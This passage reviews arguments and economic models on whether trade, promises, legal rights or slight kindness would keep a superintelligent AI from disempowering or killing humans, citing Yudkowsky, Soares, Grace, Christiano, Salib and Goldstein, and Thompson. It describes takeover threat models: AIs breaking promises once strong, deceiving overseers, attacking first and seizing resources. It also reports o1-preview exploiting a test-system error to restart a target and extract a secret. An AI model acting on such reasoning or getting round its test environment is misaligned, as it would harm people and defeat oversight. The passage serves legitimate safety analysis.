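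Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book, relies on trade more directly. It argues that people already live among powerful non-human agents, such as companies and governments, and that good constitutions keep these agents in check by setting them against each other. The chapter proposes bringing AIs into the same arrangement. It argues that if each AI is a small part of the whole and can get what it wants only through voluntary exchange, people needn't worry much about its goals, because it will have to buy any extra resources it wants.

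The argument that trade will protect people is weakest in assuming that each AI stays small. Foresight Institute admits that voluntary exchange may break down if one party becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world. Even the prospect of this is dangerous, because countries with nuclear weapons might attack first to stop a rival from taking over.

The chapter blames cruelty to animals on the lack of any system for voluntary dealings between species, and suggests that people can still set one up with AIs. Critics of this kind of proposal point to orangutans, which can do things humans can't but have no part in the human economy and have gained nothing from the voluntary exchange that has done a lot for humans.

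People could also agree to trades that harm them, because a much cleverer partner could exploit their mistakes without breaking any rule. To prevent this, someone would have to work out which trades are good for people and make the AIs care about the difference, which is much of the problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton had already questioned the assumption behind such hopes in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009). Researchers in machine ethics tended to assume that humans would stay more powerful than their machines and could therefore give them incentives to cooperate. The paper argued that a superintelligence could plausibly impose its own preferences by force, so it would have to want the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake.

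They also doubted that tests on a weak AI would reveal how a stronger one would behave. While people can still switch an AI off, it may behave the same whether it cooperates because it cares about them or only to avoid being switched off. The difference would then appear only once people could no longer switch it off.

### Hot dogs and buns

The economic argument for trading with a stronger party goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. His principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky explained it in a 2024 essay, using two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

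| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is larger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both therefore gain from any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. With this trade, Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours and makes 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

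Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects Sylvania, because it compares only trading with not trading and leaves out the option of taking what Sylvania has. Even if Freedonia took all the gains from trade, it would save only 4 of its 26 hours. Suppose it could save 10 hours by seizing Sylvania's fields and farming them itself. Although Freedonia gains from trade, it would then do better to invade, unless Sylvania could do enough damage to outweigh the extra savings.

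The example also assumes that Sylvania's workers will survive. Suppose they need all 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to live and can work at most 48 hours. Making that much food without trade takes 50 hours, so they survive only if they trade. If illness cuts their working time to 40 hours, trade still gets them more food, but not enough to survive.

Yudkowsky gives historical examples of both points. Once cars arrived, horses' work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay, and Native American land was often worth more to Europeans than anything else its owners could sell.

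### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay was mainly a reply to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He supposes that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, so the AI would lose that share of its energy if it left a gap to let the light through. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you that amount.

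Yudkowsky compares buying the sunlight from the AI to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the Earth's sunlight to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with that light itself. He thinks it would be odd if they could.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the analogy. Yudkowsky replies that he meant people don't give up even a tiny part of their wealth for a goal they have no interest in, not that Arnault is ungenerous. An AI with vast resources would lose little by sparing the Earth, but it would still need some reason to do it.

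The argument also assumes that some AI will want all the energy it can get. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building AIs until they get ambitious ones. If a company's AI went off to live on one solar panel and left everyone alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training AIs on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1-preview found that the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. It then found an error in the test system that let it start a new copy of the program, with a command to print the secret it was supposed to steal.

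That episode is better evidence of persistence at a task than of unlimited ambition, because the model was only trying to complete its assignment. Yudkowsky argues more generally that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted. If there were several powerful AIs, the Earth would be in danger even if only one of them wanted all the sunlight.

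One critic replied that the essay shows only that trade isn't guaranteed, not that AIs would prefer to kill people for their atoms. The critic argued that people would fight back, other AIs might distrust a killer, and human bodies contain little of value. Resistance and distrust could deter an AI while people and their institutions are strong enough to impose those consequences. But the critic understates what an AI could gain, because it would also get the land and the sunlight.

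### Whether people could earn their keep

People often say that an AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, argues that the only reason we don't trade with ants is that we can't communicate with them. If we could, ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops and repair cracks that people can't reach.

Ants would also be cheap cleaners. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar, so she supposes that $5 a day would attract them. Based on how fast one species strips a carcass, she estimates that the colony could move about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. Grace thinks the comparison with ants is misleading because an AI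 could explain what it wanted from us, which we can't do with ants.

She adds that even a creature with no skills can sometimes offer something by leaving. If we could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would gain. But how much we would offer depends on how much trouble it would be to kill them, so the stronger side will offer less as it gets better at killing. The trade also requires that the ants have somewhere else to go.

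Grace admits that AIs will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. But she thinks AIs may become very powerful long before that, and people might remain useful in various niches for a while.

Soares answers Grace in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), arguing that a capable enough AI will stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment. He thinks cows survive partly because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful to us than a cow, and that their numbers might collapse once we can grow meat without them. The ants in Grace's cafeteria would lose their job as soon as a robot could sweep the floor for $1 a day.

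Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people who had become useless to it. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than constantly watching them. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using few resources. If he is right, an AI would have only a weak reason to kill people as a precaution.

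Grace's argument is therefore strongest for a transitional period. An AI that took over while it still needed people to run power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, though not to pay them well if it could force them to work.

Economists have a more general reason to expect human labour to keep its value. People can earn a living without being better than an AI at anything, as long as the AI has something more valuable to do. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $1,000 worth of drug research or one company's accounts, and a person needs ten hours to do the accounts. Using the computer for the accounts costs $1,000 in lost research, so it is worth hiring the person at any wage up to $100 an hour. If the AI becomes twice as good at research, the limit rises to $200. Wages can therefore go up as AI improves, even if it becomes better than people at every job.

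This works only while computing is scarce. If anyone can buy another hour of computing for $1, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour for the accounts. People also need land and energy to live, and computers need both to run. A worker on 10 cents an hour can't outbid a data centre's owner for a field, and without the field there may be no food to buy. High wages also wouldn't protect people from an AI that could take what they owned.

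### Promises made while the AI is weak

People could try to make a deal before they lost their power. They might agree not to shut down a young AI if it promised to spend part of the universe's resources on a good future for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that the AI would break its promise once it was strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to feel bound by its word. People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation is useful in the long run, and natural selection could produce a general dislike of cheating more easily than honesty that appears only when reputation is at stake.

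Developers train AIs by gradient descent, a different process that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to improve its output. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent would lead to the same shortcut. They think even an AI trained on examples of kept promises might learn a distorted version of honesty that it could satisfy without helping people.

The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because people couldn't punish a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory with an AI that could become superintelligent. A reckless competitor is two months from finishing another AI that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI too, so the laboratory and its AI both badly need an agreement they can trust.

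Even if the AI can bind itself, the laboratory can't tell whether it has done so, or whether it is lying or mistaken about what it will want later. The AI could offer tools for checking its mind, but people would have to judge whether the tools worked. The AI may be wrong about its future self if it isn't very intelligent, and it can probably fool people if it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer should pay $8,000 only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. If the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones, clever salesmen have a reason to offer the broken ones. Wanting a car badly or hearing more promises doesn't help. Two AIs that could read each other's code might solve this problem, as two FairBots do, but people can't read an AI's mind well enough.

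Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they consider the superintelligence that such an AI might become a different party, which might not feel bound by those deals, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four.

That comparison is weaker if the young AI already understands what it is agreeing to. Checking is still a problem, but only for promises that the AI must keep after it has become stronger. If people pay an AI to find a flaw in another system, and can confirm the flaw before they pay, both sides can complete the exchange while people are still in control. Deals like this could be useful, but they can't secure anyone's future after control has passed to the AI.

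### A city ruled by mice

Laws might seem safer than promises because they don't depend on one AI's honesty. If people owned most of the world's wealth when AIs became powerful, the law might let them keep it. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founders put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. By law, the mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit.

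Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the power. We can expect that the arrangement won't last without knowing when the revolution would come or what government would follow. They think a world in which slow-thinking humans owned most things and superintelligent AIs did the work would be unstable in the same way.

Weak owners such as pensioners keep their property because the people who enforce their rights rely on the same laws. In the city of mice, nobody would have that reason to enforce the owners' rights.

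Human owners would at least understand what they owned and could hire AIs to defend it. But they would be relying on AIs to check other AIs, and the AIs' rules might not cover humans. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure there would be several AIs to hold each other to the law, since one might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might merge. The example gives good reason to doubt that legal ownership would protect people forever, but little evidence about how long the protection would last.

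### Whether slight kindness would be enough

If people can't buy or enforce their safety, it depends on the AI caring enough to spare them. Soares thinks a tiny amount of care for humans would be almost as hard to build into an AI as complete agreement with human values. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks such care might arise without anyone building it in.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. If so, even a very weak preference could determine whether people lived. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods that most of them don't believe in.

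In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano defines kindness as caring whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want. He thinks humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to this. Humans are the only species we know of that is this intelligent, and they have some kindness, so he sees no basis for being confident that AIs would have less than a millionth as much.

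Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a series of accidents, such as our ancestors trading favours, living mostly among allies and understanding other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would have a different history. Christiano answers that if many separate causes can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have some causes of their own. AIs also learn from text by people who value kindness, and developers reward them for being kind.

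Soares doesn't rule out that an AI might care a little about something like humans, but his main worry is what that concern would lead to. The AI might replace people with similar creatures that suit its tastes better. It might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. He doubts that humans would treat a young alien civilisation better, because he thinks they would want to teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they asked for.

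Christiano replies that if we tried to help some creatures and found that they hated what we were doing, we would try something else. An AI could learn that people object to being killed without having a perfect theory of human values.

This seems a good answer about killing, but it is less convincing about gradual changes, where people might agree to every step and still end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start. Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view during the exchange, coming to think it somewhat more likely that an uncaring AI would keep existing humans alive and change them to suit itself, though he still expected them to die.

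How much kindness is needed depends on how much the AI would have to give up to keep people alive. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times as much power as humanity uses now. That could keep everyone alive in artificial habitats, but it is less than a four-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that gave up that much could let all of the Earth's sunlight through. Christiano similarly thinks that people might not survive in their present bodies if an AI had only a trillionth of kindness, but that they wouldn't have to die if it had a billionth.

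These figures assume that an AI controls the whole Sun and has no urgent use for the energy. If many AIs were competing for everything in the solar system, air and food might become expensive. An AI that would pay at most $1 to save you won't save you if doing so costs $1,000. Similarly, someone who is fond of dogs may still kill one to feed his starving children.

An AI could also have selfish reasons to spare people. Shulman mentions that people might be valuable for science, and that an AI might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that an AI will understand much more later and should avoid destroying anything it might then want. Bringing humans back would probably take a lot of resources, and the restored humans would be less inclined to trust it. But an AI interested only in information could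 keep records of people instead of the people themselves.

Shulman also objects to how confidently Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die. He argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies, so the difference between likely death and near-certain death matters to them. Soares answers that his essay was only about an AI entirely indifferent to people. He adds that his main concern is losing the chance to make the future wonderful, which would be a disaster even if some humans survived.

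Their estimates differ less than you might expect from the argument. Soares said he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on his prediction that people would end up dead. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Another commenter revised their estimates to a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

Christiano's main reasons for expecting so many deaths don't depend on AIs being indifferent to people. AIs at war with one another might seize resources from people because being a few days faster could decide the war. An AI too weak to win easily might kill large numbers of people to make the rest surrender, or because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them. Slight kindness would do little to prevent this, because sparing people could make the AI lose. People may therefore be in the most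 danger while they can still threaten an AI but can no longer deter it.

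## Economic models of humans dealing with a stronger AI

Whether an AI would spare people depends partly on what it would gain by fighting them, and economists and lawyers have used games to study this. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) describes a united humanity and one AI whose goals conflict. Each side can ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. People could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI could attack with, for example, a biological weapon. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

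| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each in peace. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. This order assumes that a successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

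The game covers AIs of "moderate power", which can resist being switched off but can't defeat people without significant losses. Threatening to punish such an AI for attacking doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

### A right not to be harmed

People could offer the AI a legal right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed, while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the people exploiting it get 3,500. The AI prefers this to war, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. The peace depends on exploitation, because if people left the AI alone out of kindness, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

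The AI also has good reason to doubt the offer. People lose as much as the AI gains, so they would be tempted to break their word. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they may also want to destroy it while they can.

Even a believable promise works only for some payoffs. People must give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey and keep more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile, so the gain from a one-sided attack must be above 4,000. If the gain is 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind can end the dilemma.

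### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which people give an AI some computing power in return for a new vaccine.

Without courts, a trade like this has Axelrod's payoffs, so both sides cheat and get 1 each. If the victim can sue, cheating earns only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain, which earns them 3 each. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage stops people from bargaining by threatening to destroy it.

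Each side earns only three points per trade, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is then worth more than war.

They ignore discounting and say that including it would only mean more rounds. That is wrong if the AI discounts each later trade by a fixed factor δ. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never passes 3,000. If the two sides trade once a week, a δ of 0.9994 corresponds to about a 3% chance each year that the relationship will end. More frequent or more valuable trades would make the 5,000 threshold easier to reach.

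The total of 5,001 also depends on an odd rule that a player who attacks gets 5,000 in all, whenever the attack comes, and so loses everything it has earned from trade. If an AI could keep its earnings, it could trade 1,667 times and then attack, for a total of about 10,000. It would decide whether to attack by comparing the 5,000 with its future trades, since it would keep its past earnings either way. The paper's appendix works through a game of exactly three rounds, in which an AI that kept its earnings would attack in the last round. People could foresee this, so cooperation would unravel, as it does whenever players know which round is the last.

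Trade doesn't remove the risk of war even when it is worth more than attacking, because attacking is still the best reply for a side that expects to be attacked. If the trades are worth 5,001, a player who sees more than about a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack should attack first. To make peace the better choice when the chance is 50%, the trades must be worth at least 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds without discounting. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly because people would then be giving up something valuable, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

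They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These groups could all hurt each other, so we can't infer from this evidence how trade affects a side that could safely take everything.

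### Who depends on whom

The payoffs also change if the AI needs people to keep it running. One writer has extended the conflict game by varying how much each side depends on the other and who faces the AI. The table lists the AI's payoffs from attacking people who leave it alone and from peace.

| Situation | AI's payoff from a one-sided attack | AI's payoff from peace | Can peace be an equilibrium? |
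|---|---|---|---|
| No economic ties | 5,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Moderate ties with humanity | 4,000 | 3,500 | No |
| Deep ties with humanity | 3,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| AI that needs its developer | 1,500 | 4,000 | Yes |
| AI that can manage without its developer | 5,000 | 4,000 | No |
| AI built into a state's security system | 1,800 | 3,500 | Yes |

With moderate ties, people would prefer peace if they could count on the AI to keep it, but they can't, so they attack too. With deep ties, both sides can keep the peace despite a lot of suspicion. The AI does better to attack only if it thinks people are more than 67% likely to attack, and people do better to attack only if they think the AI is more than 80% likely to.

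In the last game, an AI that attacks a state gets only 1,800, because its data centres start to fail without people to maintain them. This works as a capacity to retaliate that nobody has to use deliberately, and it lasts until robots can do the maintenance. The same change occurs in the two developer games, where peace is possible while the AI needs its developer's computers but impossible once it has others.

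The writer then gives each side a third option. The AI can make itself hard to remove without threatening anyone, and the state can give it computing power and a limited political voice in stages, while humans keep control of some essential tasks. If both do this, they get 4,800 each, which makes peace more attractive. The writer calls this the only stable outcome, but mutual attack is also stable, because each side then gets 500 and can't do better by changing only its own choice.

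Two papers from 2026 also find that peace depends on what each side expects. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, people choose whether to trust an AI or strike first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI expects to lose by fighting, both peace and war are equilibria. If it expects to gain or break even, war is the only equilibrium. The paper adds that an AI's incentive to fight could grow if it thought people were about to attack.

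*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the conditions for cooperation don't hold today. Developers can't see what their AIs want, and the AIs have no reason to think people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break their word.

### An AI too strong to fight

A much stronger AI would have little to fear from war. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson studies this case by imagining an AI that wants to make paperclips, cares nothing for people, and needs the zinc they own. He begins with an AI that people can still punish. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. If punishing would leave them better off than letting the theft go, the AI expects punishment and buys. If it would leave them worse off,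 the AI steals.

He then removes people's defences one at a time. Once the AI is too strong to punish, there may still be other AIs nearby, equally strong, to whom people can flee. The AI gets S if it steals everything and T if it takes only part, a choice Thompson calls skimming. After a full theft people move their production to a rival that steals less, and the AI gets only s in each later period. It never buys the zinc, because skimming is cheaper. It skims instead of stealing everything if

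δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, δ must be at least 0.5. This is the same retaliation threshold as in repeated games, with S − s as the retaliation capacity. People can reduce the AI's income by moving away, without harming the AI itself.

The next case has only one AI, and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people have less reason to produce, or lack the means to, and the AI's income falls to s. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. The condition is the same as before, but here the AI's income falls without anyone choosing to retaliate. A farmer has the same motive for feeding a hen, since a starved hen lays fewer eggs.

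Thompson's last AI has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future income to protect. People move first and can produce either a large surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only for themselves, there is little to steal, and the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for goods they will make later. It pays if

β ≥ I / E,

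where E is the value of the goods to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β measures how much it values goods that arrive later. If E is 10 and I is 7, the AI pays in advance when β is at least 0.7. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson reports that people's welfare gets worse from case to case. That seems likely for the step from punishable AIs to rivals, because people go from selling their zinc to losing part of it. His payoffs don't establish it for the other steps. He uses the same symbol for what people lose to a skimming AI and to a taxing monopolist, without showing that the monopolist takes more. In the credit case, people who reach a deal get their highest payoff, the same as when they could punish the AI. They live at subsistence only if the AI is too impatient to pay.

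The credit case also assumes that people can refuse to work, but an AI strong enough to steal everything might be able to force them to. Thompson discusses slavery and argues that a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output, and would have no reason for pointless cruelty. This is not very reassuring, because cruelty often serves a purpose, as it does in chicken farming.

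According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He thinks an AI would probably be patient because it could make backups of itself and last indefinitely. But all his cases also assume that the AI wants something people make, which he justifies in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage.

He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them by accident, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. However, people who own nothing the AI wants would have no way to pay it.

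### When people and AIs have nothing to trade

Other models from 2026 cast doubt on whether there would be much trade. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people, here called Ann and Ben, one AI and a single unit of money. Ann gets 100 points if she spends the money on the AI's services, but only 5 if she buys from Ben. Ben gets 80 from the AI's services and 100 from Ann's. The AI gets 1,000 whenever it buys from itself, so it keeps any money it receives.

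If Ann buys from the AI, she gets 100 points once. If she and Ben keep passing the money back and forth, she gets 5 points every second round, which is worth more than 100 points in total only if δ is above about 0.975. In the equilibrium the paper describes, neither of them buys from the AI, even though Ann gives up a much better service each time.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a more general result. When some agents are much more capable than others, the less capable agents buy nothing from the more capable ones in equilibrium, and so gain nothing from them. If that is right, Salib and Goldstein's trades would never become valuable enough to be worth protecting.

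Ann and Ben's example assumes that the AI wants nothing from people but would still leave the two of them their money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that people and AIs could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. A capable enough AI might then ignore people's property rights and set their incomes at any level, even zero. The paper's proposals for sharing wealth assume that this doesn't happen.

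### As human work loses its value

A small example can test the models together. Suppose that what people make for the AI is worth *v* to it each year. The land and energy that keep them alive would be worth 4 a year if the AI used them itself. If it also pays people *w* a year beyond what they need to survive, peace brings it v − w a year. If it seizes everything, it gets 4 a year but pays a single cost, *K*, for the fighting. Peace is at least as good for the AI when

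(v − w) / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 / (1 − δ) − K.

The most it will pay people to keep the peace is therefore

w = v − 4 + (1 − δ)K.

Suppose δ is 0.9. Let *K* be 10 for Salib and Goldstein's traders, who can fight back, and zero in Thompson's cases, where people can't resist. Rival AIs compete for people's work until it is worth no more than the land and energy people use. The monopolist has no rivals, but assume it must leave people 1 a year as a reason to work. In the credit case, the AI waits a year for the goods, which reduces their value to 0.9v. The table shows what people get beyond survival.

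| Model | When *v* is 10 | When *v* is 6 | Peace ends when *v* falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with people who can fight back | Up to 7 | Up to 3 | 3 |
| Rival AIs | Up to 6 | Up to 2 | 4 |
| Monopolist AI | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One deal on credit | Up to 5 | Up to 1.4 | 4.4 |

When human work is valuable, people get something in every model, though the monopolist never pays them more than it must. As *v* falls, the monopolist is the first to abandon them, because it has to cover their upkeep and also give them a reason to work. Competition between AIs doesn't help once *v* is below 4, since no rival wants people who cost more than they produce. Thompson's AI would have ignored people who refused to produce a surplus, but the AI here would take their land.

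Once people's work no longer covers the cost of keeping them alive, only those who can fight back are safe, and they are protected by the threat of war, not by trade. When *v* is 3.5, the AI loses 0.5 a year by keeping them, but it accepts the loss because a war would cost more.

Patience has a different effect here than in Thompson's model. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, peace with people who can fight back ends when *v* falls below 3.9 instead of 3. The AI suffers the losses of a war once but keeps the land forever, so the more it cares about the future, the sooner it attacks. Patience protects people only while they are worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Thompson's list of what must go wrong therefore needs a fourth item, that human output is worth less than human upkeep. When that is true, even a patient AI with rivals may get rid of people.

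Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger more openly. They say that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of computer chips could keep hiring people, since people don't need chips to survive. They also think a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. In the example, this would reduce the value of the resources people use. If that value fell from 4 to 1, the monopolist would keep the peace until *v* was 2. The outcome then depends on whether people's work loses value faster than the resources that keep them alive do.

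Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by going to war, and that rights could help a moderately powerful AI earn enough to become that powerful. People would then face a later war they were certain to lose. To prevent this, they propose attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without supervision, with heavy penalties for breaking it. In the published version (Salib and Goldstein 2026), they describe the rights as "not a panacea" and identify many ways a catastrophic conflict could still happen.

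The original paper also suggests systems that would destroy things the AI values, such as advanced chip factories, if it attacked. In the example, these would raise *K*. With δ at 0.9, a *K* of 40 would protect people even if their work were worth nothing, but with δ at 0.99, *K* would have to be 400. The system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it, and people would rely on the power to retaliate, which the trades were meant to make unnecessary.

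A gradual decline in *v* could lead to war before *v* fell to the level at which the AI would otherwise attack. Suppose everyone can see that *v* will fall from 10 to 2 over the next five years. The AI has no reason to hurry, because it can profit from people's work now and attack later. But people have a reason to shut it down while they still can, and if the AI expects them to try, it has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade prevents this kind of war because it makes both sides richer, but trade can prevent war only if both sides expect it to last.
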